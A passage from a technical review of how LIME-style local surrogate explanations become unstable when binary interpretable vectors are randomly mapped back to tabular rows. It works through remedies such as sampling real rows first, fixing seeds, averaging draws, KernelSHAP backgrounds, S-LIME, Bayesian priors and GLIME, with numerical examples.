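2. Draw 5,000 binary vectors and save them. Each position is 1 with the probability of the explained row's bin.
3. Map the saved vectors back twice, independently. For a 1, draw a value from the explained row's bin. For a 0, choose one of the other bins in proportion to its probability, then draw a value from it.
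4. Query the black box with both sets of rows and fit a surrogate to each. In the default method that Garreau and von Luxburg describe, the weights depend only on the vectors, so both fits use the same weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 200 new sets of vectors.

Let $\hat\beta_{k}$ and $\hat\beta'_{k}$ be a feature's two coefficients from the $k$-th of $K$ sets of vectors. The variance due to the backward mapping is approximately

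$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat\beta_{k}-\hat\beta'_{k}\bigr)^2,$$

because the two coefficients differ only in the draws. The variance due to the choice of vectors is the covariance between $\hat\beta_k$ and $\hat\beta'_k$ across the sets. Equivalently, if $\rho$ is their correlation, the backward mapping accounts for a share $1-\rho$ of the total variance.

This takes two million queries for each explained row, which is feasible for a random forest but time-consuming for a slow model. With 200 pairs, the estimate of the variance due to the draw has a standard error of about 10% of its value.

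An experimenter could also separate the effect of the choice of bins from that of the choice of values by saving LIME's table of drawn bins and redrawing only the values. The earlier example with two features, in which the black box outputs 1 only if both values are at least 5, shows what to expect with 100 samples.

| What the two runs share | Typical difference between their coefficients |
|---|---|
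| Nothing | 0.096 |
| The binary vectors | 0.085 |
| The binary vectors and the bins | 0.074 |
| The binary vectors, the bins and the values | 0 |

Here the choice of vectors causes 22% of the variance, the choice of bins 18%, and the values inside the bins 59%. The typical differences fall more slowly than the variance does because they are square roots of variances, so the drop from 0.096 to 0.085 could be misread as showing that the vectors explain only 12% of the instability.

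Two cases have known answers and can be used to check the code. For text with a fixed tokenisation, two runs with the same vectors must give identical coefficients, so the backward mapping's share of the instability is zero. For tabular data and a black box that adds up separate contributions from its features, the share is practically 100%, because the average output for each vector is exactly linear in the ones and zeros. The surrogate can therefore fit these averages perfectly, and its coefficients have the same expected value for any set of vectors.

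Garreau and von Luxburg's 100 runs on linear functions are an example of the second case, so practically all the scatter in their coefficients must come from the backward mapping. This scatter can be small with 5,000 samples. For example, if ten features, each spread evenly from −10 to 10, all have a slope of 1, and the explained row is in the top quarter of each range, every coefficient is about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.4.

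For real models the share will usually lie between these extremes. It depends on how much of the surrogate's error comes from interactions between features, which the linear surrogate cannot represent, and how much comes from the spread of model outputs for each vector. If the weights are nearly equal, one can estimate the share from a single set of vectors by mapping each vector back twice. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates the average variance for a vector, and dividing this by the surrogate's mean squared error gives the estimated share. In the two-feature example this is 0.0896/0.1152, or 78%, the combined share of the bins and the values.

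This shortcut needs 10,000 queries instead of two million, but it doesn't apply to lists of selected features, only to coefficients. Measuring the instability of those lists would require comparing the lists from paired runs. In Patel's runs with LIME's default bins, the surrogate typically left about 38% of the variation in the forest's outputs unexplained. Mapping each vector back a second time would show how much of that unexplained variation came from the random draw.

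## Can one sample real inputs first and never map back?

For tables, an explainer can start from complete rows instead of binary vectors, because translating a row into ones and zeros involves no random choice. Sokol and colleagues propose drawing rows first, querying the black box on them, and only then working out each row's ones and zeros, so no vector has to be mapped back to a row. But this change does not make explanations more stable by itself, because the randomness moves into the choice of rows.

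### The two orders

| Step | LIME's order for tables | Rows first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a bin at random for each feature | Draw a complete row at random near the explained row |
| 2 | Record a 1 where the bin matches the explained row's bin, otherwise a 0 | Query the black box with this row |
| 3 | Draw a number at random inside each bin | Look up the bin of each value |
| 4 | Query the black box with the resulting row | Record a 1 where the bin matches the explained row's bin, otherwise a 0 |
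| 5 | Fit the surrogate to the ones and zeros | Fit the surrogate to the ones and zeros |

The random draw inside the bins disappears. Looking up the bin of a known value takes its place, and that has only one answer.

For the loan applicant who is 40 and earns $35,000, the sampler might return a 52-year-old who earns $41,000, for whom the black box outputs 0.7. The sampled age is outside the applicant's age bin and the income is inside the applicant's income bin, so the vector is (0, 1). The explainer stores the row, the output and the vector together. LIME would have chosen the bins first and then drawn an age from the chosen bin, and 52 is one of many ages it could have drawn.

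Storing each row with its vector guarantees that the vector describes the row the black box received. LIME's code does not guarantee this when a bin has zero width.

The stored rows are also reusable. To compare quartile bins with deciles, one can translate the same 5,000 rows twice and fit two surrogates without any new queries. LIME samples bins first and generates rows from them, so new bins require new rows and another 5,000 queries.

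### Where the randomness goes

Suppose the new sampler draws rows from exactly the distribution that LIME's procedure produces. Let $q(x)$ be the probability of a row $x$ under that distribution, and let $z'=\varphi(x)$ be its binary vector. Then

$$q(x)=P(z')\;q(x\mid z').$$

LIME picks a description and then a row that fits it, which corresponds to the right-hand side. Sampling rows first corresponds to the left-hand side. Both orders produce each pair of vector and output with the same probability, so the coefficients vary by the same amount from run to run.

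In the one-feature example, the black box outputs 1 for values of 5 and above, and the explained value, 4, lies in the bin from 2 to 7. If the sampler draws half its values evenly from that bin and a quarter from each of the other two, then translates them into interpretable features, the expected coefficient is −0.1. Its standard deviation with 100 samples is about 0.10, as it was with the backward mapping.

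Sokol and Flach write that sampling in the original representation makes surrogate explanations more robust and less volatile. This is true only if the new sampler also picks rows whose model outputs differ less when they share the same interpretable vector. Neither paper that recommends sampling first measures how it affects stability. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still random and that only a fixed random seed guarantees the same explanation every time.

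Sampling real inputs first also doesn't help someone who has only a binary vector. The stored pairs can be used as a lookup table, but the table may contain no row for the vector (0, 1), or 40 rows with different outputs. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that mapping back to an input is then as random as before. This limitation applies to some decision-tree surrogates when they query the black box about one of their own branches.

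### What the sampler now has to do

Sampling ones and zeros automatically keeps the comparison tied to the explained input. Every variation of a sentence is the same sentence with some words missing. The effect is weaker for tables, because LIME draws rows from the whole range of the data. Even so, every vector records how a row differs from the explained one, and the sampler is certain to produce many combinations of differences. Sokol and Flach warn that sampling rows first gives up this locality and diversity, so the new sampler must provide both.

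It is not obvious how far from the explained value the sampler should reach. In the table below, it draws values evenly within a distance $r$ of the explained value 4, staying between 0 and 10.

| Distance $r$ | Samples with a 0 | Expected coefficient | Standard deviation, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | none | |
| 2 | 0% | none | |
| 3 | 17% | +0.40 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 38% | +0.07 | 0.10 |
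| 5 | 44% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.10 |

At a distance of 1, the black box gives the same output for every sample, so there is nothing to explain. Sokol and colleagues point out that the sample must include points to which the black box assigns different classes or clearly different probabilities.

At a distance of 2, the sample meets that requirement, but the method still fails. Values from 5 to 6 give an output of 1, but every sampled value lies in the bin from 2 to 7, so the binary feature is always 1 and a regression cannot estimate its effect. When real inputs are sampled first, the sample therefore has to cross the edges of the bins as well as the black box's decision boundary.

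When the distance $r$ is at least 3, there is a coefficient, but its sign depends on $r$. With $r=3$, the only values outside the bin lie between 1 and 2, where the output is 0, so being in the bin appears to raise the output. Larger distances also include values above 7, where the output is 1. Each coefficient is a correct comparison of the bin with a different set of values outside it. The spread between runs is lower in only one of the four cases.

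The sampled inputs need to be diverse when there are several features. If nearly every sampled applicant in a different age bin from the applicant being explained is also in a different income bin, the regression cannot separate the two effects. LIME avoids this by drawing the bins independently, but this produces unrealistic rows.

Bins also protect against impossible values, because a number drawn inside a bin stays within the range of the training data. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* added normally distributed noise to five numerical features of 250 people from the US census dataset Adult. About 73% of the resulting rows broke a physical limit, mostly through negative capital gains or losses. Both amounts are zero for most people, and symmetric noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three rows out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between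 features did no better. Picking real rows from each person's 150 nearest neighbours in the training data produced no violations.

### Samplers around one flower

Sokol and colleagues compared several samplers on the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They trained a random forest as the black box, picked one flower, and had each sampler generate 150 points around it. They then plotted the points by sepal length and width and coloured them by predicted species.

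Some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest decision boundary when the flower was far from it, and Sokol and colleagues expect this to be common in data with many features. The samples were also clearly unbalanced between species, so the surrogate's training has to correct for that. The comparison is visual and shows that the choice of sampler matters, but it includes no repeated explanations or measure of fidelity.

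They name two samplers as suitably local. Mixup, originally a way of creating extra training data, takes a weighted average of two rows. Suppose the explained flower has a sepal 5.0 cm long and 3.4 cm wide, and another flower's sepal measures 6.5 by 3.0 cm. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the new point is 5.3 by 3.32 cm. Each new point lies between the explained row and a real row, and it moves toward another class if the second flower belongs to one.

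Growing Spheres searches for the boundary directly. It generates points in a ball around the explained row and enlarges the ball until the black box classifies one of them differently. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) then draws the surrogate's training sample evenly from a second ball centred on that boundary point, so the sample is likely to contain both classes. However, the surrogate describes the nearest stretch of boundary, which may be some way from the explained row.

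They tested this on four real data sets, scoring how well the surrogate's classifications matched a random forest's at points very close to each explained row. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance level. On credit card data, LIME scored 0.67, LIME with a tuned kernel width 0.70, and their method 0.85. On the other three data sets, their method beat tuned LIME by 0.09 to 0.15. LIME ran without bins, so neither method mapped anything back, and the gain came from sampling in a better place.

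### Methods that start from complete inputs

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, remove the random draw entirely by using the training data as the sample. Their method proceeds as follows.

1. Group the training rows by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups.
2. Find the training row nearest to the explained one.
3. Fit a linear regression to all the rows in that row's cluster.

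Every step of DLIME gives the same result each time. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and the default LIME software ten times each on one patient from each of three medical data sets, with two black-box models per data set. They compared the lists of selected features using the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index). DLIME's distance was always 0. LIME's averaged between 9% and 18% for random forests and between 39% and 58% for neural networks.

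A distance of 0 follows from the design, and a method that returned the same arbitrary list for every patient would also achieve it. Zafar and Khan did not measure DLIME's fidelity, and there are reasons to doubt it. They used two clusters for every data set, so the "local" sample can be a large part of the training data. In the hepatitis data, 64 of the 80 usable patients were for training, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 rows for estimating the effects of about 20 features. If the two clusters roughly matched the two diagnoses, the black box would also have given similar outputs throughout each cluster, leaving little variation to explain. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small data sets may reduce the accuracy of DLIME's local predictions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) say in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* that DLIME may miss subtle patterns of the model.

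Zafar and Khan do not state whether DLIME bins its features. If it does, it clearly starts with real rows and then converts them to interpretable features. If it doesn't, the surrogate works on the original values without any mapping. Either way, DLIME never has to turn an interpretable vector back into a row.

#### Whole images

In 2019, Sokol and colleagues considered sampling whole inputs first meaningless for images, because randomly chosen pixels do not form a picture. Generative models have since made it possible. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) generates complete variations of a photograph and then derives the interpretable features. One version uses a normalizing flow, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers and back without loss. It moves this list partway toward a random one and converts the result into a new, realistic face.

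Such a change affects every segment a little, so "present" and "absent" no longer apply. POMELO gives segment $i$ a score instead:

$$r_i=1-\frac{D(x_i,\tilde x_i)}{\max_v D(x_i,v)}.$$

Here $x_i$ and $\tilde x_i$ are the segment's pixels in the original and the new picture, $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences between them, and the denominator is the largest possible difference. An unchanged segment scores 1, and one changed by a quarter of the maximum scores 0.75. The surrogate is a linear model with these scores as inputs.

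POMELO therefore follows the order that Sokol and colleagues proposed, but without binary features and for a different reason. LIME's backward mapping for images was already deterministic, so there was no randomness to remove. Ademi and colleagues wanted to avoid pictures with black or grey patches, which are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. By their measure of distance from that data, the flow's pictures scored 398, real photographs 413 and pictures with black patches 717.

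The forward mapping still discards information. Lightening a segment and darkening it by the same amount give the same score, but only one of these changes may affect a prediction of blond hair. So the black box's output can vary among pictures with identical scores, just as it varies among table rows with identical vectors.

Ademi and colleagues tested stability on 80 photographs of celebrities, with five explanations for each. The generative samplers gave explanations comparable in stability to those from covering segments in black or grey. Covering each segment with its average colour gave explanations about ten times as stable as either method. Generating 1,000 pictures took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with a diffusion model, compared with 2 for LIME's patches. As with tables, the same samples can be reused, in this case for several segmentations.

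#### Original values without bins

In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) ensure that the sample contains both classes. They make 150 copies of the explained row, each with a little added noise. From each copy, they search for a small change that flips the predicted class, then, from that new point, for another that flips it back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the decision boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to all the pairs approximates that boundary.

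ABLE's average $R^2$ across 18 black boxes was between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the search method, compared with 0.50 for LIME. The 0.83 came from the only version that just needs to query the model. The other three need the model's gradients, so they cannot explain a true black box. Khadka and colleagues also tested each method on points from its own kind of neighbourhood, which makes the $R^2$ values hard to compare. ABLE's stability score was 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME, but this score measures whether the top five features remain after a small change to the input, not how much explanations vary between reruns on the same input.

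HF-LIME, the method in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, draws a random direction from the explained row and then a random distance, with short distances more likely. It therefore generates few distant samples instead of giving them low weights afterwards. It then fits a surrogate made of connected straight pieces.

The experiments also included LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way as HF-LIME but fits an ordinary linear surrogate. Averaged over five data sets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower. Most of HF-LIME's improvement therefore came from better sampling rather than from the new surrogate. Both methods had an advantage over LIME, however, because the test points came from the same kind of neighbourhood as their samples.

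ABLE and HF-LIME both fit their surrogates to the features' values, without bins or binary vectors. They have no interpretable representation to map into or out of, so they are not examples of the remedy. Adding bins to them would not be straightforward. Take a standardised, normally distributed feature with quartile bins, and a row in the middle of an inner bin. At a kernel width of 0.1, the narrowest in the HF-LIME experiments, only about four of 5,000 samples would fall outside that bin, so the surrogate would have almost no zeros to learn from.

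### Real rows against LIME's own

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tested the effect of a better sampler more directly by keeping LIME's weighting and surrogate and replacing only the sampled rows. The black box was a random forest that used six features from the Adult census data, two numerical and four categorical. For each of 250 people, the experiment found the 150 most similar training rows and drew 1,500 samples from them with replacement, keeping each row's features together. LIME's own sampler generated the same number of rows for comparison.

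The surrogates were then compared with the forest on 50 similar people outside the training data.

| Measure | LIME's own rows | Resampled real rows |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared disagreement on similar people | 0.01718 | 0.00642 |
| Mean absolute error for the explained person | 0.089 | 0.043 |
| Rows flagged as anomalous | 35.90% | 4.20% |

The squared disagreements correspond to typical errors of about 13 and 8 percentage points. LIME's disagreement was higher in all ten random splits of the data.

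According to the paper, this comparison does not isolate a single cause. Keeping features together is unlikely to explain the improvement, because shuffling each feature separately left the disagreement almost unchanged, at 0.0066. Closeness to the explained person is a more likely explanation, and it also matches how the test cases were chosen.

Neither sampler converted a binary vector into a row, because the experiment ran with binning switched off for the two numerical features and LIME draws categories directly. The improvement is therefore evidence that choosing better rows helps, but the experiment didn't test what happens when an explainer converts such rows into bins.

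Resampling did not make the explanations fully repeatable either. A second draw from the same 150 rows changed the top-ranked feature for 8% of people. The experiment did not rerun LIME's own sampler, so it does not show whether 8% is an improvement.

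## Can the backward mapping be fixed, averaged or outweighed by more samples?

Fixing the random draw makes it repeatable, and averaging over several draws or taking more samples shrinks its effect. All three make explanations more stable, but none restores the information missing from the binary vectors, so a stable explanation can still be wrong about the explained row.

### Fixing the random seed

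A computer generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed. With the same seed and settings, LIME draws the same vectors and rows, so the coefficients are identical.

When the seed is fixed, the coefficients agree only because the program repeats the same draw, so their agreement is no evidence that another draw would give a similar answer. In the one-feature example, where the black box outputs 1 from 5 upward and the explained value is 4, the expected coefficient is −0.1, but about 13% of runs with 100 samples give a positive one. A user whose seed gives a coefficient of +0.02 will see that value every time.

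Fixing the seed also allows someone to choose the explanation. If a company tries 20 seeds in this example, the chance that at least one gives a positive coefficient is about 94%. The company could then publish that seed, and others could reproduce the result.

A better definition of stability compares results across seeds. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) does this for prediction algorithms in general, measuring how much predictions change when the training data stay the same but the seed varies. By this definition, fixing the seed does not improve stability, because the variance across seeds doesn't change.

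Repeating a draw is still useful for audits. If an applicant disputes an explanation, the lender can regenerate the exact rows and outputs behind it, and an auditor can check them for impossible values. This takes some care because LIME's software sets the seed when the user creates the explainer. Each explanation then uses up random numbers, so a second explanation of the same row by the same explainer will differ from the first. *Explainability Fact Sheets*, by Sokol and Flach, suggests listing the sources of uncertainty with every explanation, including any reliance on synthetic data. For LIME, reporting the seed and how much the explanation varies across other seeds would be more informative than reporting the seed alone.

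A shared seed also makes it easier to detect a change in the model. Suppose an updated black box outputs 1 only for values of 5.5 or more, which changes the expected coefficient from −0.1 to −0.2. With 50 samples of each digit and separate seeds, the measured change has a standard deviation of 0.14, larger than the change itself. If both models receive the same rows, only values between 5 and 5.5 can affect the comparison, and the standard deviation falls to 0.04.

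### Choosing one row for each vector

The explainer can instead map each binary vector to one fixed row. The backward mapping is then the same for every seed, so only the choice of vectors can vary between runs. But the explanation now depends on the chosen row.

In the one-feature example, suppose an interpretable 1 always maps to 4, the explained value. If an interpretable 0 always maps to 1, the black box outputs 0 for both inputs and the coefficient is 0. If it always maps to 8.5, the black box outputs 1 there and the coefficient is −1. Both 1 and 8.5 are legitimate representatives of "outside the bin". Since this black box outputs only 0 or 1, any pair of representatives gives −1, 0 or 1, never the average difference of −0.1. More samples do not help, because every sample repeats the same two queries.

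Representing a middle bin's absence by the average value outside it can fail, because that average may fall inside the bin. Suppose the bin runs from 2 to 7, values below it average 1, values above it average 8.5, and the two outer bins are equally likely. The average outside value is then 4.75, so the explainer would test the bin's absence with a value from the bin itself. A single representative has to come from one side of the bin, which leaves values on the other side unrepresented.

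Images have the same problem, since a fill colour is a fixed representative. In *LIMEtree* (2020), a paper on surrogates built from decision trees, changing the fill from each segment's average colour to black reversed the order of the two most important segments, even though both explanations used the same binary vectors. White and black hid information about equally well on average, but Sokol and Flach warn that white may work poorly for a photo of a dog in the snow. Tan and colleagues give a geometric reason for the problem. All of LIME's sampled pictures lie between the original and its covered version, so LIME explores the black box in only one direction, which the fill colour determines.

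Fixing the ones is easier to justify than fixing the zeros. If every 1 maps to the explained row's own value, the all-ones vector returns the explained row, as it does for text and images. With zeros still drawn at random, the expected coefficient in the example becomes 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the value 4 and 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for the value 6, so the explanation now distinguishes two values on opposite sides of the decision boundary. The coefficient's standard deviation with 50 samples of each digit also falls, from 0.099 to 0.071. However, the coefficient no longer describes the whole range from 2 to 7, so labelling it with that range would be misleading.

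A fixed set of several representatives can reproduce the average. Mapping a 1 to 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 in turn gives an average output of 0.4, and mapping a 0 to 1 and 8.5 gives 0.5. The difference is the coefficient of −0.1, obtained with seven queries and no randomness. However, a grid of five values for each of ten features has almost ten million rows, so with more than a few features the explainer has to return to random sampling.

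### Averaging over many draws

With averaging, the explainer maps the same vector back $R$ times and gives the surrogate the mean of the $R$ outputs. That mean is an estimate of $m(z')$, the expected output for the vector, and its variance is $s^2(z')/R$. For the simple case in which all vectors are equally likely and have equal weights, the variance of each coefficient is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat\beta_j]\approx\frac4n\left(\text{average squared misfit}+\frac{\text{average }s^2(z')}{R}\right)=\frac4Q\Bigl(R\times\text{misfit}+\text{average }s^2(z')\Bigr),$$

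where $n$ is the number of sampled vectors and $Q=nR$ is the total number of queries.

The second form shows that, for a fixed $Q$, the variance is lowest when $R=1$, so sampling more vectors, if the explainer can, is a better use of queries than averaging. Each new vector comes with a new draw, so it reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeated vector reduces only one. The two options give the same variance when the linear surrogate fits the averages perfectly.

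The exception is when there are few enough vectors to query them all. The choice of vectors then adds no variation, and extra queries can only be used for repeated draws. The table below compares the options for the two-feature example, where the black box outputs 1 only if both values are at least 5.

| Design | Queries | Standard deviation of a coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random vectors, one row each | 100 | 0.068 |
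| 100 random vectors, ten rows each | 1,000 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 random vectors, one row each | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| All four vectors, 250 rows each | 1,000 | 0.019 |

Averaging can also make an explanation look more faithful than it is. In this example, the surrogate's expected $R^2$ rises from 0.50 with one row per vector to 0.77 with ten, because the surrogate no longer has to predict individual outputs. The expected coefficients stay the same, and the surrogate is no better at predicting the black box's output for any single row. An $R^2$ from averaged outputs is therefore not comparable with one from ordinary LIME.

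A user who cannot change the explainer can average its results. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* proves that bagging, which averages many models trained on random resamples of the data, can make any prediction algorithm with bounded output stable across seeds. The equivalent for LIME is to run it $K$ times and average the coefficients, which divides their variance by $K$. In the one-feature example, keeping two reports within 0.05 of each other 95% of the time takes about 30 runs of 100 samples each, and a single run with 3,000 samples would do equally well. If LIME selects only five features per run, the average can contain many more than five, because different runs select different features.

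An extra random step does not necessarily make a method noticeably less stable. *LEMON* (2021) explains models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, and approximates part of its procedure by extra random sampling. (It is unrelated to the local sampling method of the same name.) For each data set, it took 100 predicted matches and non-matches and explained each one twice, with different seeds. The two explanations were about as similar to each other as LIME's were. But sample size also affects this comparison, so it does not measure how much noise the extra step adds.

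### KernelSHAP and the choice of average

KernelSHAP averages in this way by design. A 1 keeps the explained row's exact value, and a 0 takes its value from each row of a background set in turn. For $m$ background rows $b_1,\dots,b_m$, the output assigned to a vector is

$$\hat m(z')=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\,b_{k,\bar S}\bigr),$$

where $S$ is the set of features with a 1 and $\bar S$ the set with a 0. With a fixed background set, KernelSHAP is fully deterministic if it also queries every vector.

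In Patel's experiment, with 12 features and 40 background rows, covering every vector except the two extremes would have taken 163,760 queries, but the limit was 60,000, enough for at most 1,500 vectors.

A fixed background set is also a choice of representatives, but a larger one. In the one-feature example, KernelSHAP's score for the value 4 is the black box's output of 0 minus the average output over the background. If the background is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the score is −0.5, but if it contains only values below 5, the score is 0. A random background of 40 rows would typically put the score within about 0.08 of −0.5. Reruns with the same background would repeat the same error, but comparing several backgrounds would reveal the uncertainty.

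Averaging also requires a decision about which rows belong in the average. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they study and how they summarise the results. Two ways of removing features are especially relevant here:

$$\text{marginal: }\;\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad\text{conditional: }\;\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

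The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole population, and the conditional version draws them only from rows that share the known values. KernelSHAP uses its background set to estimate the marginal version. Tabular LIME draws every feature separately, so it also loses the dependence among the missing features.

Suppose half of all loan applicants are young with low incomes, and the other half are older with high incomes. A black box outputs 1 for a high income and ignores age. For an older, high-earning applicant, the marginal average gives income a score of 0.5 and age a score of 0. The conditional average gives each 0.25, because knowing that the applicant is older is enough to infer the high income.

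The marginal scores describe what this model uses better, but they depend on its outputs for young high earners, who do not exist in the data. The conditional scores avoid those rows but give credit to a feature the model ignores. Covert and colleagues show that only the conditional version is consistent with the rules of probability when the black box estimates the probability of a class. That is a good reason to use it to learn what each feature reveals about the outcome, but a weaker one when an auditor wants to know whether the model uses age. Conditional averages are also harder to estimate, since few rows may share the required values. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in either average but cannot turn one into the other.

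### Letting a test choose the sample size

More samples reduce the noise from both the draw and the choice of vectors, but a user does not know in advance how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to choose the number as it runs. They first ran ordinary LIME 100 times on one patient from a breast cancer data set with 30 features. The black box was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, and their order varied.

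S-LIME chooses features one at a time with lasso and tests each choice as follows.

1. Find the two candidates that correlate most strongly with the remaining error, and call their estimated correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$.
2. Accept the leader if its advantage is large enough:

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2\;\ge\;Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}}.$$

3. Otherwise, estimate a larger sample size, $n'=n\,(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$, generate $n'$ samples and start the selection again.
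4. If $n'$ exceeds a limit set by the user, run once more at the limit and skip the tests.

As before, $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two features' contributions in one sample. The factor of 2 is there because the test is about a repeat run, which would have its own noise. $Z_\alpha$ is the threshold for the chosen error rate $\alpha$, and $Z_p$ is the observed advantage in the same units. With 1,000 samples, an error rate of 5% and an observed $p$-value of 0.2, S-LIME would need about 3,800 samples. The limit is necessary because two features with exactly equal influence would never pass the test reliably.

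The test does not separate the two sources of noise and does not need to, because $v$ includes the variation from the random draw on a binned table. A noisier backward mapping therefore automatically leads to more samples.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIME and S-LIME by running each 20 times on data from a breast cancer patient, with S-LIME limited to 10,000 samples. The table gives the average Jaccard index, which measures overlap between lists.

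| Length of the list | LIME | S-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The index of 0.61 corresponds to one feature coming first in 15 of LIME's runs and another in the other five. S-LIME's index is high, at 0.85, but it corresponds to one feature coming fifth in 14 runs and another in the other six, so two runs still disagreed about the fifth feature 44% of the time. The two features had similar influence, and Zhou and colleagues expect a higher limit to make the choice more consistent.

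In the sepsis experiment, LIME's lists of five had indices of 0.26 and 0.18, while S-LIME's reached 1.00 and 0.78. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, while LIME always used 1,000. These comparisons show that a larger budget helps, but not that S-LIME beats ordinary LIME with the same number of queries. S-LIME's practical advantage is that it can stop early for easy cases. But it tests each step separately and compares only the two leading candidates, so the chance that a whole list repeats can be lower than the chosen confidence level.

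Passing the test does not guarantee a sound explanation. On the formula with five inputs, S-LIME's index was 1 for every list length. At the point being explained, the formula's slope is about 10.9 in the first input and 11.3 in the second, yet Zhou and colleagues expected the first to be selected before the second. The index would be 1 whichever of the two inputs all twenty runs agreed on.

### Adding a prior or an interval

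Bayesian statistics combines data with a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use this in *BayLIME* to stabilise the surrogate's coefficients. For a single coefficient, the combination has the form

$$\tilde\beta=\frac{\kappa\mu_0+n\hat\beta}{\kappa+n},$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from $n$ samples, $\mu_0$ is the prior's value and $\kappa$ is the number of samples that the prior is worth.

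The prior is the same in every run, so it reduces variation from both the draw and the choice of vectors. Suppose it has the same weight as the data in the one-feature example. The standard deviation then halves to 0.05. With a prior value of 0, the expected coefficient also halves, to −0.05, and 13% of runs still have the wrong sign. The ridge penalty in ordinary LIME has this effect because it is equivalent to a prior centred on zero. A prior value of −1 gives an expected coefficient of −0.55, and a prior value of +1 gives +0.45, which has the wrong sign. In both cases the sign hardly ever changes between runs, so the added stability is only as trustworthy as the prior. A sound prior, perhaps from an independent analysis of the model, can make many queries unnecessary, but an unsound one can mask the query results.

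BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), keeps the prior weak and reports a credible interval for each coefficient, a range that probably contains its value. It can also estimate how many more queries would narrow the interval to a chosen width. Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a prior-free counterpart to BayesLIME.

The interval shows the noise but doesn't reduce it. In the one-feature example with 100 samples, it would extend about 0.19 on either side of the estimate, wide enough to warn a reader that the sign is uncertain. Narrowing it to 0.05 on either side takes about 1,500 samples, which also reduce the noise from the backward mapping. But the interval narrows around −0.1 whether the explained value is 4 or 6, because it measures uncertainty about the average over the bin and leaves out the error from using that average for one row.

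BayesLIME also assumes that the noise is the same for every vector, apart from the effect of the proximity weights. A random backward mapping breaks this assumption. In the two-feature example with the row (8, 8), the output never varies for the vector (1, 1) but has a variance of 0.16 for (1, 0). Because BayesLIME treats distant samples as noisier measurements, its intervals can be too narrow when the weights are very uneven, as can the confidence intervals behind the Coefficients Stability Index.

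### Sampling where the weights are high

Tan and colleagues address instability from uneven weights. GLIME-Binomial, one version of their method, draws nearby samples more often instead of giving distant ones a low weight. For images, it keeps each segment with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Every sample then counts equally. The coefficients approach the same limit as LIME's, and the guaranteed sample size no longer grows exponentially with the number of segments.

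The GLIME experiments use images with a fixed cover for each segment, so the backward mapping is deterministic and the improvement over LIME comes only from how the vectors are chosen and weighted. For one ImageNet picture, with a kernel width of 0.25 and 16,384 samples, two LIME explanations had a Jaccard index of 0.38 and an $R^2$ of 0.00, compared with 1.00 and 0.99 for GLIME-Binomial.

Those scores may be a poor measure of the explanation's quality. At this width, the formula covers each segment with a probability of about one in nine million. For a picture with 20 segments, 96% of runs of this size would contain only copies of the original. In those runs, the surrogate would divide the black box's output equally among the segments because it has no intercept. The explanation would be perfectly stable and fit its samples almost perfectly, but it would not show which segments matter. If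 the experiment used the formula as written, we would expect this failure to produce near-perfect scores.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the picture and does not need a cover colour, so its explanations cannot depend on that choice. It scored 0.95 for stability and 0.56 for $R^2$ on the same picture.

Drawing samples in proportion to their weights, as GLIME-Binomial does, could also reduce noise from a random backward mapping in tables, if the weights fall steeply as mismatches increase. Suppose there are ten features with quartile bins and 5,000 samples, the weight is divided by four with each mismatch, and the output variance is the same for all vectors. This sampling would then cut the standard deviation due to the mapping about eightfold without extra queries. LIME's default weights for tables are nearly equal, so with them it would make almost no difference.

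## Can a decision-tree surrogate remove the need for a backward mapping?

A decision tree needs no backward mapping if the explainer fits it to the original values of the sampled rows. The black box and the surrogate then receive the same numbers, and the tree's splits replace the bins. However, some explainers fit the tree to ones and zeros, or use a tree only to choose the bins. For tables, these explainers still have to turn binary vectors into rows.

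### How a tree chooses its own bins

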